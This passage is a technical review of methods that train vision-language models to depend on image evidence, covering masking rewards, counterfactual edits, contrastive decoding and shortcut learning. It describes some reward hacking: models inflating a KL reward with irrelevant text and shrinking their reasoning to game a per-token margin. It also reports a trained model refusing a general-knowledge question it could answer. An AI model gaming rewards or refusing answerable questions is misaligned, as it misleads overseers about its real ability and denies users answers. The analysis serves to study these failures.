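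$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\bigr) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

Here $o$ is a sampled response to question $q$, and KL measures how much its probabilities change when the masked image $I_{\text{mask}}$ replaces the original $I$. The coefficient $\gamma$ weights that change. The last two terms penalize high entropy, or very uncertain output, with either image.

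PAPO rewards this change in every response, right or wrong, wherever the covered patches are. A model that relies on the car park could benefit as much as one that relies on the wheels. PAPO also rewards responses that masking makes more likely. The reward term is $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the response's probability with the original image divided by its probability with the masked one. The term is 0.31 when masking halves the probability and 0.19 when masking doubles it.

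PAPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 58.8% with GRPO to 61.7%. About three-fifths of the gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. But the KL term has no upper limit, and a model can increase it by writing irrelevant text. With the term's weight $\gamma$ set to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO. Larger models collapsed at lower values of $\gamma$, and blacking out the whole image hastened collapse.

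Wang and colleagues also tried covering the most prominent objects, but this worked less well than covering random patches. More targeted methods may therefore do worse too, although the most prominent object is not always the one the question is about. *CFPO* (2026) adds a similar divergence term to GRPO and reports better results than PAPO.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured dependence on the image for each token of a response. *Evidence-RL* describes their method, VPPO, as based on attention weights, but it too compares two versions of the image. VPPO blacks out each small patch with a probability of one half to make an altered image $I'$, and scores token $t$ by

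$$S_t = \text{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t}, I) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t}, I')\bigr)$$

where $o_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. In a geometry solution, the score tends to be high for numbers and the names of shapes. VPPO trains only on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. It also multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that grows with the response's average score. Wrong answers have negative advantages, so VPPO discourages a wrong answer more strongly if it relied on the image. Evidence-RL does the opposite and gives such an answer slightly more reward than a wrong guess.

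VPPO averaged 57.5% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Huang and colleagues also trained on a random 40% of tokens, a kind of control that earlier work on human guidance had lacked. This gave 54.8%, while choosing the 40% by dependence on the image gave 57.1% without the other change, so the choice of tokens did matter. But most of the total improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.3% before reinforcement learning.

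### Rewarding a changed answer

Zafar and colleagues used image swaps to train CORAL, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training question, they found a very similar image with a different recorded answer and rewarded the model with

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} \neq \hat{a}^-]$$

where $\hat{a}$ is its answer to the original image, $a^*$ the right answer, and $\hat{a}^-$ its answer after the swap. A right answer that changes earns 1.5, and a right answer that stays the same earns 1. A wrong answer that changes still earns 0.5, so part of the reward is for inconsistency. As in their swap test, the original answer may also still be right after the swap, and the model would then earn the bonus by abandoning it.

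On 400 medical questions, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. The 95% interval for this gain is about 1 to 13 points. The largest gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, which also supplied training data. Zafar and colleagues compared CORAL with the original model and with two models trained on other data. They did not report results for the same training without the swap bonus, so the bonus's contribution is unknown.

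The bonus did not make the model more sensitive to image shuffling. When the image patches were shuffled, CORAL kept its answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. In the other main result, the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, but a model that changes its answer less often has fewer chances to make this error. As a share of changed answers, these errors fell less, from 29% to 20%.

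Unrelated images seem to be a poor basis for this kind of comparison. In *VC-OPD* (2026), a small model learns from a larger one, and an altered image shows which tokens depend on the picture. Masking, blurring and erasing objects all improved on training without an altered image, while a mismatched image did much worse. CORAL also swapped images, but its replacements were similar to the originals.

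### Results on nine benchmarks

*Evidence-RL* reports an average gain of 5.94 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table compares it with published versions of VPPO and PAPO:

| Benchmark | Original | VPPO | PAPO | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 81.8% | 85.9% | 90.9% | 88.9% |
| SpatialEval | 59.2% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| HallusionBench | 68.6% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4% | 49.4% | 47.9% | 54.0% |
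| FREAK | 12.2% | 12.7% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| MathVista | 63.1% | 67.9% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| MMBench | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| ScienceQA | 84.0% | 88.4% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| Average | 61.2% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 67.1% |

PAPO scored higher than Evidence-RL on CountBench and SpatialEval, although counting and spatial relations make up more than half of Evidence-RL's training questions. Over a quarter of Evidence-RL's total gain came from FREAK, which asks about unusual details in pictures. For a picture of a rickshaw with three tyres, the original model and PAPO answered "two", and the model trained with the margin answered "three". That model still got almost three-quarters of FREAK's questions wrong. SophiaVL-R1, which rewards good reasoning without altering the image, scored 24.2% on FREAK, so the improvement there may not require evidence masking.

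The gain was 4.59 points when training started from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 1.33 from Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.34 from Qwen3.5-9B. No score fell on any benchmark. These comparisons show the effect of the whole training procedure, but the rival models were trained on different data, and the original models received no extra training.

### Separating the margin from ordinary training

To isolate the effect of the margin, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B twice on the same questions for the same number of steps, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with the margin added:

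| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | With margin | Difference made by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.80% | 89.90% | 93.90% | 4.00 |
| SpatialEval | 52.73% | 40.45% | 54.35% | 13.90 |
| HallusionBench | 47.20% | 57.93% | 78.10% | 20.17 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44% | 72.90% | 73.10% | 0.20 |
| FREAK | 9.95% | 18.73% | 23.12% | 4.39 |
| MathVista | 80.00% | 73.40% | 83.75% | 10.35 |
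| MMBench | 88.03% | 79.44% | 88.58% | 9.14 |
| MMMU | 66.21% | 36.00% | 75.67% | 39.67 |
| ScienceQA | 90.78% | 82.24% | 93.61% | 11.37 |
| Average | 62.46% | 61.22% | 73.80% | 12.58 |

On VLMsAreBlind, which tests the perception of simple shapes, accuracy rose by more than 26 points with either reward, and the margin added only 0.20. On MMMU, training for correctness alone lowered accuracy by 30.21 points, which accounts for most of the margin's 39.67-point advantage. Such declines account for nearly three-fifths of the margin's advantage across all nine benchmarks. On the four benchmarks where both versions improved, the margin added an average of 7.2 points, mostly because of HallusionBench.

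The researchers also retrained VPPO and PAPO on the same data, and these models scored 37.3% and 33.2% on MMMU. Three different rewards led to similar falls, so the cause may be something the runs shared, such as the 64-token limit on responses during training. If so, the margin may have helped by keeping the model from adapting too closely to a narrow task, rather than by teaching it to use evidence. The retrained PAPO model also often fell into repetitive loops, and its average dropped to 41.1%. Since Wang and colleagues had found that larger models need a smaller $\gamma$, this may reflect a poor setting of $\gamma$ more than a flaw in comparing whole images.

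The gain over the untrained model is uncertain too. Mirai, which distributes a compressed copy of Qwen3.5-9B, lists the model's scores as 93.7 on VLMsAreBlind and 69.3 on HallusionBench. *Evidence-RL* reports 46.44 and 47.20 before training. Its VLMsAreBlind score is identical to the one it reports for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Different prompts or shorter reasoning could also explain the low scores, in which case training might have restored abilities that the original model already had. These two benchmarks account for more than half of the 11.34-point average gain. The comparison with correctness-only training is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the starting scores.

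### Checks on the evidence signal

The researchers tested whether the margin depends on masking the right region or whether masking any patch has the same effect. The average margin was 0.268 with the COCO boxes, but only 0.015 when they used a box around a random object as the evidence region. On 41 counting questions, the margin also fell steadily as they moved the box further from its original position, from 0.501 with a large overlap to 0.219 with little or none. In another comparison in the paper, local masks distinguished evidence better than masks over the whole image.

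In 63.4% of cases across 500 counting questions, removing the evidence region reduced support for the answer more than removing the controls did, compared with 50% expected by chance. For questions about whether an object is present, the figure was 55.0%. Both figures fell below 50% when the picture was blank, so the signal comes from the image, though it is noisy.

These checks concern the score, and none of them involves a model trained with random boxes. That is the important comparison, because Shrestha and colleagues had found that random guidance improved accuracy as much as human guidance did. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) includes a related control, comparing a model trained on real images with one trained on grey images, using the same questions and reward. On the paper's own task, the grey images produced almost none of the improvement. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry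 problems that the PAPO and VPPO papers also used for testing, training without images had produced much of it. Higher accuracy after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned from the images.

Another version of Evidence-RL averaged the margin over every token of the reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. A model can exploit this by leaving out words such as "so" and "let's look", which depend little on the picture. If three words in a 50-word explanation have a margin of 0.6 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.036. Keeping only those three words raises it to 0.6. The model's reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 49.3 when only the answer counted. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2".

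This version earned more reward in training, but its average benchmark gain was slightly smaller, at 10.60 points against 11.34. It still did much better on FREAK, scoring 30.35% against 23.12%. The shorter reasoning evidently didn't stop the model from noticing unusual details, though it gave users less to check.

Rewarding dependence on the image also affected questions that need no image. Some ScienceQA questions came with a blank picture. One asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, which the benchmark marks as correct, while the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. The paper presents this as the intended behaviour, but the question is about general knowledge, and most people who asked it would want the answer. The reward has no term for declining to answer, so training did not directly teach this reply.

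The paper gives examples of these replies but not their rate. Qwen3.5-9B answered 93.61% of ScienceQA correctly after training, so at most 6.4% of its answers there could have been refusals. Its accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points on average. The problem therefore seems to arise when a question comes with an uninformative picture. *CARGO-VL* addresses such cases by training models to accept evidence from the text.

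### The same comparison when answering

Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison without training the model. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran the model on the original image $v$ and on a noisy copy $v'$, and combined its scores for each possible next token $y$ after the question $x$:

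$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y) = \text{softmax}\bigl[(1 + \alpha)\, \text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\, \text{logit}(y \mid v', x)\bigr]$$

The logits are the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. Apart from a constant, the expression in brackets is the token's ordinary log-probability plus $\alpha$ times the amount that noise lowers it. Evidence-RL measures the same kind of drop after removing a region, but uses it to update the model.

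Suppose that for a photograph of a three-wheeled car, "four" scores 2.0 and "three" scores 1.8. With the noisy copy, the model relies more on its prior, and the scores become 2.5 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 1, the combined scores are 1.5 for "four" and 3.1 for "three", so the probability of "three" rises from 45% to 83%. Noise also affects words that only make a sentence grammatical. Leng and colleagues therefore excluded every token less than a tenth as likely as the top choice for the original image.

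Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points on the object benchmark POPE. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the POPE results highly misleading, and *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that the method does not reduce object hallucination. In free-form text, the improvement came from excluding unlikely tokens. Leng and colleagues had compared their method with sampling from all possible tokens, so excluding unlikely ones could improve the results even without the noisy image. Greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token, is a fairer baseline.

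*Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) is closer to Evidence-RL because it blacks out only the relevant objects. On a test with two objects in each scene, blacking out each object separately worked better than blacking out both together or the whole image. Like other forms of contrastive decoding, it has to process an altered image every time the model answers. *ClearSight* (2025) notes that this greatly increases running time, and that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent. Evidence-RL needs altered images only during training.

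## When the mask itself becomes a shortcut

Painting over the wheels in a photograph of a car removes the wheels and adds paint. A model in training can use either change to decide when to answer "unknown". If every edited image in the training set lacks the evidence, the rule "edited means absent" gives the right answer for all of them without the model having to detect wheels. DeFacto uses randomly masked copies to prevent this. Gurram measured how much such control edits matter by training medical models with and without them.

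### How Gurram trained MedScope-4B

The resulting model, MedScope-4B, is the small one that asserted only 9.6% of erased lesions. It starts from Qwen3.5-4B. Gurram left the vision encoder unchanged and trained low-rank adapters on the language model, using these kinds of image:

| Training image | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Original scan with a lesion | Present, with a box around it |
| Lesion erased | Absent |
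| Same-shaped edit elsewhere (control edit) | Present, with the same box |
| Lesion pasted into a healthy scan | Present |
| Unedited healthy scan | Absent |
| Blurred, noisy or wrong scan | Ask for a better image |

The erasures come from two tools, the inpainting network LaMa and a method that transplants healthy tissue from elsewhere in the scan. A program wrote the training responses from the experts' outlines of the lesions. A typical response zooms in on the lesion, gives a short template explanation and ends with the correct action.

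Training had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 images. In the second, the model made four attempts at each image, and Gurram fine-tuned it on the best successful attempts. The third mixed these images with ordinary medical questions and cut false findings on healthy validation scans from 12.7% to 7.7%. The Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) is how much more often a model denies or refers a finding after an erasure than after a control edit. Most of the gain in ESG came from the first stage, which reached 0.735, compared with 0.758 for the finished model.

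### Training on erasures alone

To look for the shortcut, Gurram trained versions of the first stage with different edited images. The test used 125 scans in which TELEA, an older tool not used in training, had filled a patch of tissue away from the lesion by smoothly spreading the surrounding colours into it. The lesion remained fully visible, so "absent" was always the wrong answer.

The model trained on erasures alone denied 43.2% of these lesions. Adding control edits cut this to 16.0%, and the full recipe, which also includes pasted lesions, gave 23.2%. The table adds rates for two other tools, calculated from the reported ESG and false claims on the assumption that the models never asked for a better image:

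| Edited images in training | After LaMa edit (familiar) | After TELEA edit (unfamiliar) | After Stable Diffusion edit (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Erasures | 24% | 43% | 24% |
| Erasures and pasted lesions | 24% | 43% | 29% |
| Erasures and control edits | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| All three (full recipe) | 16% | 23% | 18% |

Gurram concludes that the model trained on erasures learned to treat any inpainted image as lesion-free, but the table suggests a narrower shortcut. That model missed 24% of the lesions after LaMa and Stable Diffusion edits, and on the main test it missed about a fifth even in unedited scans. Roughly half of the 43.2% therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to miss lesions. The other half appeared only with TELEA, whose smooth patches may be easier to detect. Control edits reduced both problems.

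The main test used LaMa for all its edits, so it would not have exposed this. On that test, the model trained on erasures alone scored an ESG of 0.708, close to the full recipe's 0.735, and reported erased lesions as present less often (6.8% against 11.9%).

Pasted lesions should also have contradicted "edited means absent", since they put a lesion in an edited image. They did not help on TELEA, possibly because a pasted lesion leaves different traces from a filled hole. The full recipe did slightly worse there than control edits without pasted lesions, but the difference is nine scans, from one training run of each version.

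The control edits used in training may not need to match the erasures exactly. Versions with matched and unmatched control edits had almost the same ESG on the main test (0.744 and 0.753), and Gurram considers the comparison inconclusive.

### Whether more "absent" answers would have been enough

Counterfactual images also increase the share of training answers that are "absent", which could make a model assert fewer lesions whatever the image shows. Gurram tested this by replacing the counterfactual images with enough unedited healthy scans to keep that share the same. The resulting model had an ESG of only 0.215 and asserted 73.5% of erased lesions. Across three runs each, the average ESG was 0.741 when training included counterfactual images and 0.279 when it did not.

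Answering "absent" more often therefore doesn't explain the improvement. A healthy scan can differ from a diseased one in overall appearance, so a model may be able to tell them apart without finding the lesion. Erasing the lesion from a diseased scan leaves nearly everything else unchanged. The recipe also worked on MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model, which reached an ESG of 0.721 with counterfactual images and 0.374 without them.

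### Edits right beside the lesion

An ordinary control edit is made elsewhere in the scan, so a model could still learn that an edit where the lesion should be means the lesion is absent. The ring control tests for this shortcut by filling a ring that has the same area as the erasure and starts two pixels outside the lesion, which leaves the lesion intact. Gurram also made a restored version, by erasing the lesion and then putting its original pixels back, and a version with half the lesion erased.

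The table shows how often the first-stage model denied or referred 143 validation lesions that it had found in the unedited scans:

| Version of the scan | LaMa | TELEA |
|---|---|---|
| Edit elsewhere | 4.2% | 12.6% |
| Ring around the lesion | 7.7% | 20.3% |
| Lesion erased, then restored | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| Half the lesion erased | 19.6% | Not tested |
| Lesion erased | 86.7% | 92.3% |

With LaMa, putting the lesion back lowered the denial rate from 86.7% to 7.0%, even though the restored version still has an edited margin around the lesion. The model's answer therefore depended on the lesion's own pixels.

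With TELEA, the ring result was high enough to trigger a warning that Gurram had set in advance. A follow-up compared the trained model with the original Qwen3.5-4B on 112 lesions that both had found. Training doubled the denial rate after ring edits, from 6.2% to 12.5%, and after distant edits, from 4.5% to 8.9%. The rate rose 1.8 points more for ring edits than for distant ones, with a 95% interval from −8.0 to 11.6. This fits a general sensitivity to unfamiliar edits, but the interval is too wide to rule out a location shortcut, and the comparison was post hoc. Of the trained model's 14 denials after ring edits, 12 were on chest X-rays. Some lesions in those images are diffuse and may extend past their outlines, so the ring may have covered real evidence.

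### Editing tools that the model has not trained on

On the same 125 scans, MedScope-4B had an ESG of 0.752 with LaMa and 0.720 with transplanted tissue, the two tools used in training. Most of this sensitivity carried over to tools not used in training, with an ESG of 0.664 for TELEA and 0.640 for Stable Diffusion.

The two unfamiliar tools caused different errors. In a larger set of 219 scans, after a TELEA control edit, the first-stage model denied 12.9% of the lesions it had previously found, compared with 2.7% after a LaMa control edit. With Stable Diffusion, the model mainly erred by reporting lesions that had been erased. In 41 of 45 such cases, it drew its box at the erased site, where Stable Diffusion may have generated new tissue that looks like a lesion. No physician checked these images, so some of the "false" reports may be reasonable.

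Unfamiliar edits can also make a model look better than it is, even if it never trained on this task. Gemini 4 Argon asserted 32.8% of the lesions erased with LaMa but only 8.8% of those erased with TELEA. Gurram attributes the difference to the model detecting the smooth patches TELEA leaves. But its ESG hardly changed (0.536 with LaMa and 0.560 with TELEA). These figures imply that the model denied or referred up to 35% of intact lesions after TELEA control edits, compared with at most 14% after LaMa ones.

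Training with a wider range of tools did not clearly solve the problem. Gurram continued training the first-stage model with LaMa, blurring, average colours with noise, and shuffled pixels. ESG on TELEA was only 0.017 higher than after the same amount of further training without the extra tools, with an interval from −0.034 to 0.067. Four tools may be too few, or too unlike TELEA, for a model to learn to ignore edits in general.

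### What each way of removing a region leaves behind

Every way of removing a region leaves something that a model could use:

| Method | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Black box | The region's outline, size and position |
| Random noise | The same outline, and a texture unlike that of a photograph |
| Visual tokens set to zero | Vectors unlike those that the language model normally receives |
| Visual tokens set to the local average | An unusually uniform patch, and evidence already mixed into neighbouring tokens |
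| Inpainting | Shadows, unnatural texture or a newly generated object |

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they removed parts of images to explain image classifiers' decisions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ordinary photographs. The classifier ResNet-50 increasingly labelled them "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", labels that fit the pattern of black squares better than the picture. A vision transformer did not show this bias when they dropped the tokens for those patches instead of painting them black.

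Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias in ResNet-50 by training it on images with random patches removed. Because masks appeared with every label, they did not help predict any of them. If masks appear only with the answer "unknown", training instead teaches the model to associate masks with that answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) notes that the bias varies with how much of the input is missing, which is a reason to make control edits cover the same area as the masks.

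A mask can also leak information through its shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information in a masked image into three terms:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the correct class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the image after filling. The first term is the information $x'$ gives about the class once the mask is known, and the second is the information the mask gives on its own. The third is a correction, which falls to zero if a classifier can work out the exact mask from $x'$. An image with a visible mask therefore contains all the information the mask gives about the class. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, blacking out the object still shows which side it was on.

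The mask alone can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues used several methods to mark the pixels that mattered most to a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network they trained on only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that results under ROAD still depended on the geometry of the mask.

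*Evidence-RL* replaces visual tokens with a local average, zeros or noise, and compares how well the resulting change in the model's output distinguishes evidence regions from control regions. It measures this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control region, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.669 for the local average, 0.641 for zeros and 0.629 for noise.

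The paper explains this order by treating a region's tokens as a sum, $b + e$, where $b$ is ordinary context and $e$ is the evidence. An ideal edit would remove only $e$. If $J$ is how strongly the answer's score responds to small changes in the tokens, the three edits change the score by about

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} \approx J(\delta - e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} \approx -J(b + e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{noise}} \approx J(\xi - e)$$

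All three contain the desired effect, $-Je$. Averaging adds an error from $\delta$, the difference between the neighbours' average and the true context. Zeros remove the context as well, and noise adds a random disturbance $\xi$. Averaging is therefore best if $\delta$ is small, which is plausible for a patch of lawn but less so for a black tyre against a pale road. The formula also holds only for small changes, and removing a whole object may be too large a change.

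The measured advantage is modest. Even with averaging, a control region outscores an evidence region in about a third of pairs. Noise beat zeros at one of the two points measured in the model's output.

Inpainted images look the most natural, but a network can still detect the edits. The two physicians in Gurram's study could barely detect them, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, while a small network trained to spot them distinguished control-edited scans from originals with an AUC of 0.83. Such traces don't necessarily change a VLM's answers much. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased objects from photographs by inpainting and compared these erasures with placebo edits, which should not change the answer. On the two models they checked, the placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as the erasures did. But *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*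 (2026) reports that even convincing fills can cause a model to name the wrong object in a caption.

The choice of fill doesn't always matter. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compared images with and without their written words to find the internal signals that a VLM uses for reading. Suppressing the signals found when LaMa removed the words lowered reading performance by 69.6 points, compared with 67.8 for a diffusion model and 64.2 for simple blurring. Suppressing signals found by editing random boxes lowered it by only 0.1 points. Because such different fills gave similar results, traces specific to any one of them are unlikely to explain the effect.

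### Controls for a convincing masking study

Some image editors redraw the entire picture even when asked to remove one object, so a local control edit isn't enough. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks for this by asking the editor to change nothing. Removing an object flipped 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's direct answers and 13.8% of its answers after reasoning. Redrawing the same pictures without changes shifted the answers much less in both cases, so the traces left by redrawing don't alone explain the effect of removal. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) applies the same idea to the examples it gives a model, by having the image generator also redraw the ones whose content stays the same.

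Evidence-masked and control-masked images should match even in file format. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) processed both the same way. Accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence masked and 59.2% with a control region of equal area masked. The control mask changed accuracy by only 1.1 points from the original images, so the mask itself did little harm.

For the question of how many wheels a car has, a thorough study would include these versions of the photograph:

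| Version | Right answer | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Four" | The model can't count the wheels |
| Redrawn by the editor without changes | "Four" | It reacts to the editor's general traces |
| Patch of road filled | "Four" | It treats any edit as missing evidence |
| Ring around each wheel filled | "Four" | It treats edits near the wheels as missing evidence |
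| Wheels removed, then restored | "Four" | It reacts to the edited margin |
| Wheels removed | "Unknown" | It relies on the prior, or some evidence remains |
| Wheels removed with an unfamiliar tool | "Unknown" | It has learned the traces of one tool |
| Unedited, with the wheels out of frame | "Unknown" | It declines only when it detects an edit |

People should also check that the wheels are really gone, since "unknown" is the wrong target if they are still visible. The unfamiliar tool also needs its own control edits. Without them, Gurram's model trained on erasures alone would have looked best on TELEA, because it reported only 2.4% of the erased lesions as present, compared with 7.2% for the full recipe.

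## What counterfactual data augmentation does for generalisation

Counterfactual data augmentation adds minimally changed examples with changed labels to the training data. It is meant to stop a model from relying on cues that merely accompany the answer, so that the model copes better when those cues change. Suppose an editor could remove the wheels from every photograph of a car without leaving a trace. A model trained on the edited photographs could not use traces of editing as a cue, but it could still fail on photographs unlike those in its training set.

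### How an edit cancels a shortcut

Take 200 photographs and the question "Is there a dog?" Half show a park and half show a room, and most of the dogs are in the park. The table gives the number of pictures with and without a dog, first in the original set and then after adding edited copies:

| Scene | Originals | Plus copies with each dog erased | Plus copies with a dog added to each empty scene |
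|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 90 with, 10 without | 90 with, 100 without | 100 with, 100 without |
| Room | 10 with, 90 without | 10 with, 100 without | 100 with, 100 without |

In the original images, the rule "a park means a dog" is right 90% of the time. When both kinds of edited image are added, it is right only 50% of the time, while looking for the dog still works every time. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 apply the same principle with real photographs.

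Erasing dogs without adding any only partly removes the correlation between parks and dogs. In the middle column, 47% of the park pictures contain a dog, compared with 9% of the room pictures, so the park remains a useful cue.

Evidence masking with "unknown" as the target weakens the language prior even less. If 95 of 100 photographed cars have four wheels and each photograph gets a copy with the wheels masked, a model can answer "four" whenever it detects wheels and "unknown" otherwise. It will be right on 195 of the 200 pictures without counting. The training set also needs cars edited to have three wheels, so that answering without counting produces more errors.

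### Valid cues that nobody edits

The argument assumes that the edits cover every valid cue. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined what happens when they don't, using natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In their example, a caption mentions two children eating a pizza, and the second sentence says that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the second sentence contradict the caption, and so does changing "two" to "three". If people only edit the verb, the model may learn to check the verb and ignore the number.

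Their toy model shows how this happens. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each cue $j$ equals $y\mu_j$ plus random noise with a variance of 1, so a larger $\mu_j$ means a more reliable cue. A linear model predicts $y$ from a weighted sum of the cues, with the weights that minimise the squared error:

$$w = \mathbb{E}[xx^T]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[xy]$$

Suppose the verb has strength 0.6, the number word 0.8 and a shortcut 1.0. Editing the verb changes its cue by $-2y\mu_j$, which moves the cue to its usual value for the opposite label. The number word stays the same while the label flips, so it matches the label in the original but not in the edited copy, and its average correlation with the label is zero. The same is true of the shortcut, so the model can't distinguish the number word from the shortcut.

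The table gives the resulting weights, and the accuracy on new data in which the shortcut has become random:

| Training data | Verb | Number word | Shortcut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% |
| Both valid cues edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% |
| Only the verb edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

Editing both valid cues gives the ideal model. Editing only the verb removes the shortcut but loses so much valid information that the model does worse than with no edits. If the verb had been the stronger cue, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, editing only the verb would have reached 79% and been worthwhile.

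Joshi and He put the break-even point at a squared strength of about 0.77 for the edited cue, when the squared strengths of the valid cues sum to 1. Calculating the error directly from their assumptions gives 0.5. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a different linear classifier, and their formula also gives 0.5 for this case. They call the problem myopia. Adding two constraints to training improved accuracy on unfamiliar text by 1.0% to 5.9%.

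The toy result suggests that evidence masking could teach a model to ignore useful evidence, though this is an inference. Suppose a detector always marks a dog's head as the evidence, and the trainer masks the head and sets the target to "unknown". The tail then appears in both answered and unanswered examples, so the model learns nothing from it. If a dog is behind a sofa with only its tail showing, the model may decline to answer even though the tail is enough to identify it. In the toy sentences, changing the verb changes the right answer. But a dog with a masked head and a visible tail is still recognisably a dog, so the "unknown" label is wrong.

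Joshi and He tested the idea on real sentences by training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on one type of edit at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edited copies. The baseline used 1,400 ordinary examples from the same dataset, SNLI.

| Training set | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: number words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
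| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on either of the first two types of edit helped on tests of the same type and hurt on the other three. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because this broad category includes many of the other changes. The pattern was much weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. For example, training on replaced words raised accuracy on number words from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edited copies, so the unedited examples may have kept the other cues useful.

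Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. SNLI already had a link between negation and contradiction, and the edited data made it stronger because inserting "not" is a quick way to make one sentence contradict another. On test sentences in which a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training with edits.

### The same amount of ordinary data

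Adding edited examples also makes the training set larger, which usually helps regardless of what the examples contain. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) controlled for this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* by training RoBERTa on 1,700 original SNLI examples, on those originals plus their edited versions (8,300 examples in total), or on 8,300 ordinary examples. They tested it on MNLI, which poses the same task with more varied texts.

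Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the ordinary set of equal size. They did worse than both on sentences with an irrelevant negation added. Edited sentences repeat most of the original wording, so the edited set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set (42,500 against 60,200). Writing an edit takes people roughly as long as writing a new example, so the researchers saw no obvious value in collecting such edits for training. The trade-off is different for images, because software can edit a photograph much faster than a person can write a new question.

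Joshi and He found that whether counterfactual edits work better than ordinary data depends on the amount of data and the model being trained. With fewer than about 2,000 examples, training on edits gave better results on MNLI, but the advantage disappeared as the sets grew. With the full edited set, BERT scored about the same either way (60.2% with edits and 59.7% without), while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A model with broad pretraining may already use most of the cues that the edits reveal. If so, current VLMs would gain less from edits than these results for older models suggest, but neither experiment tested a VLM.

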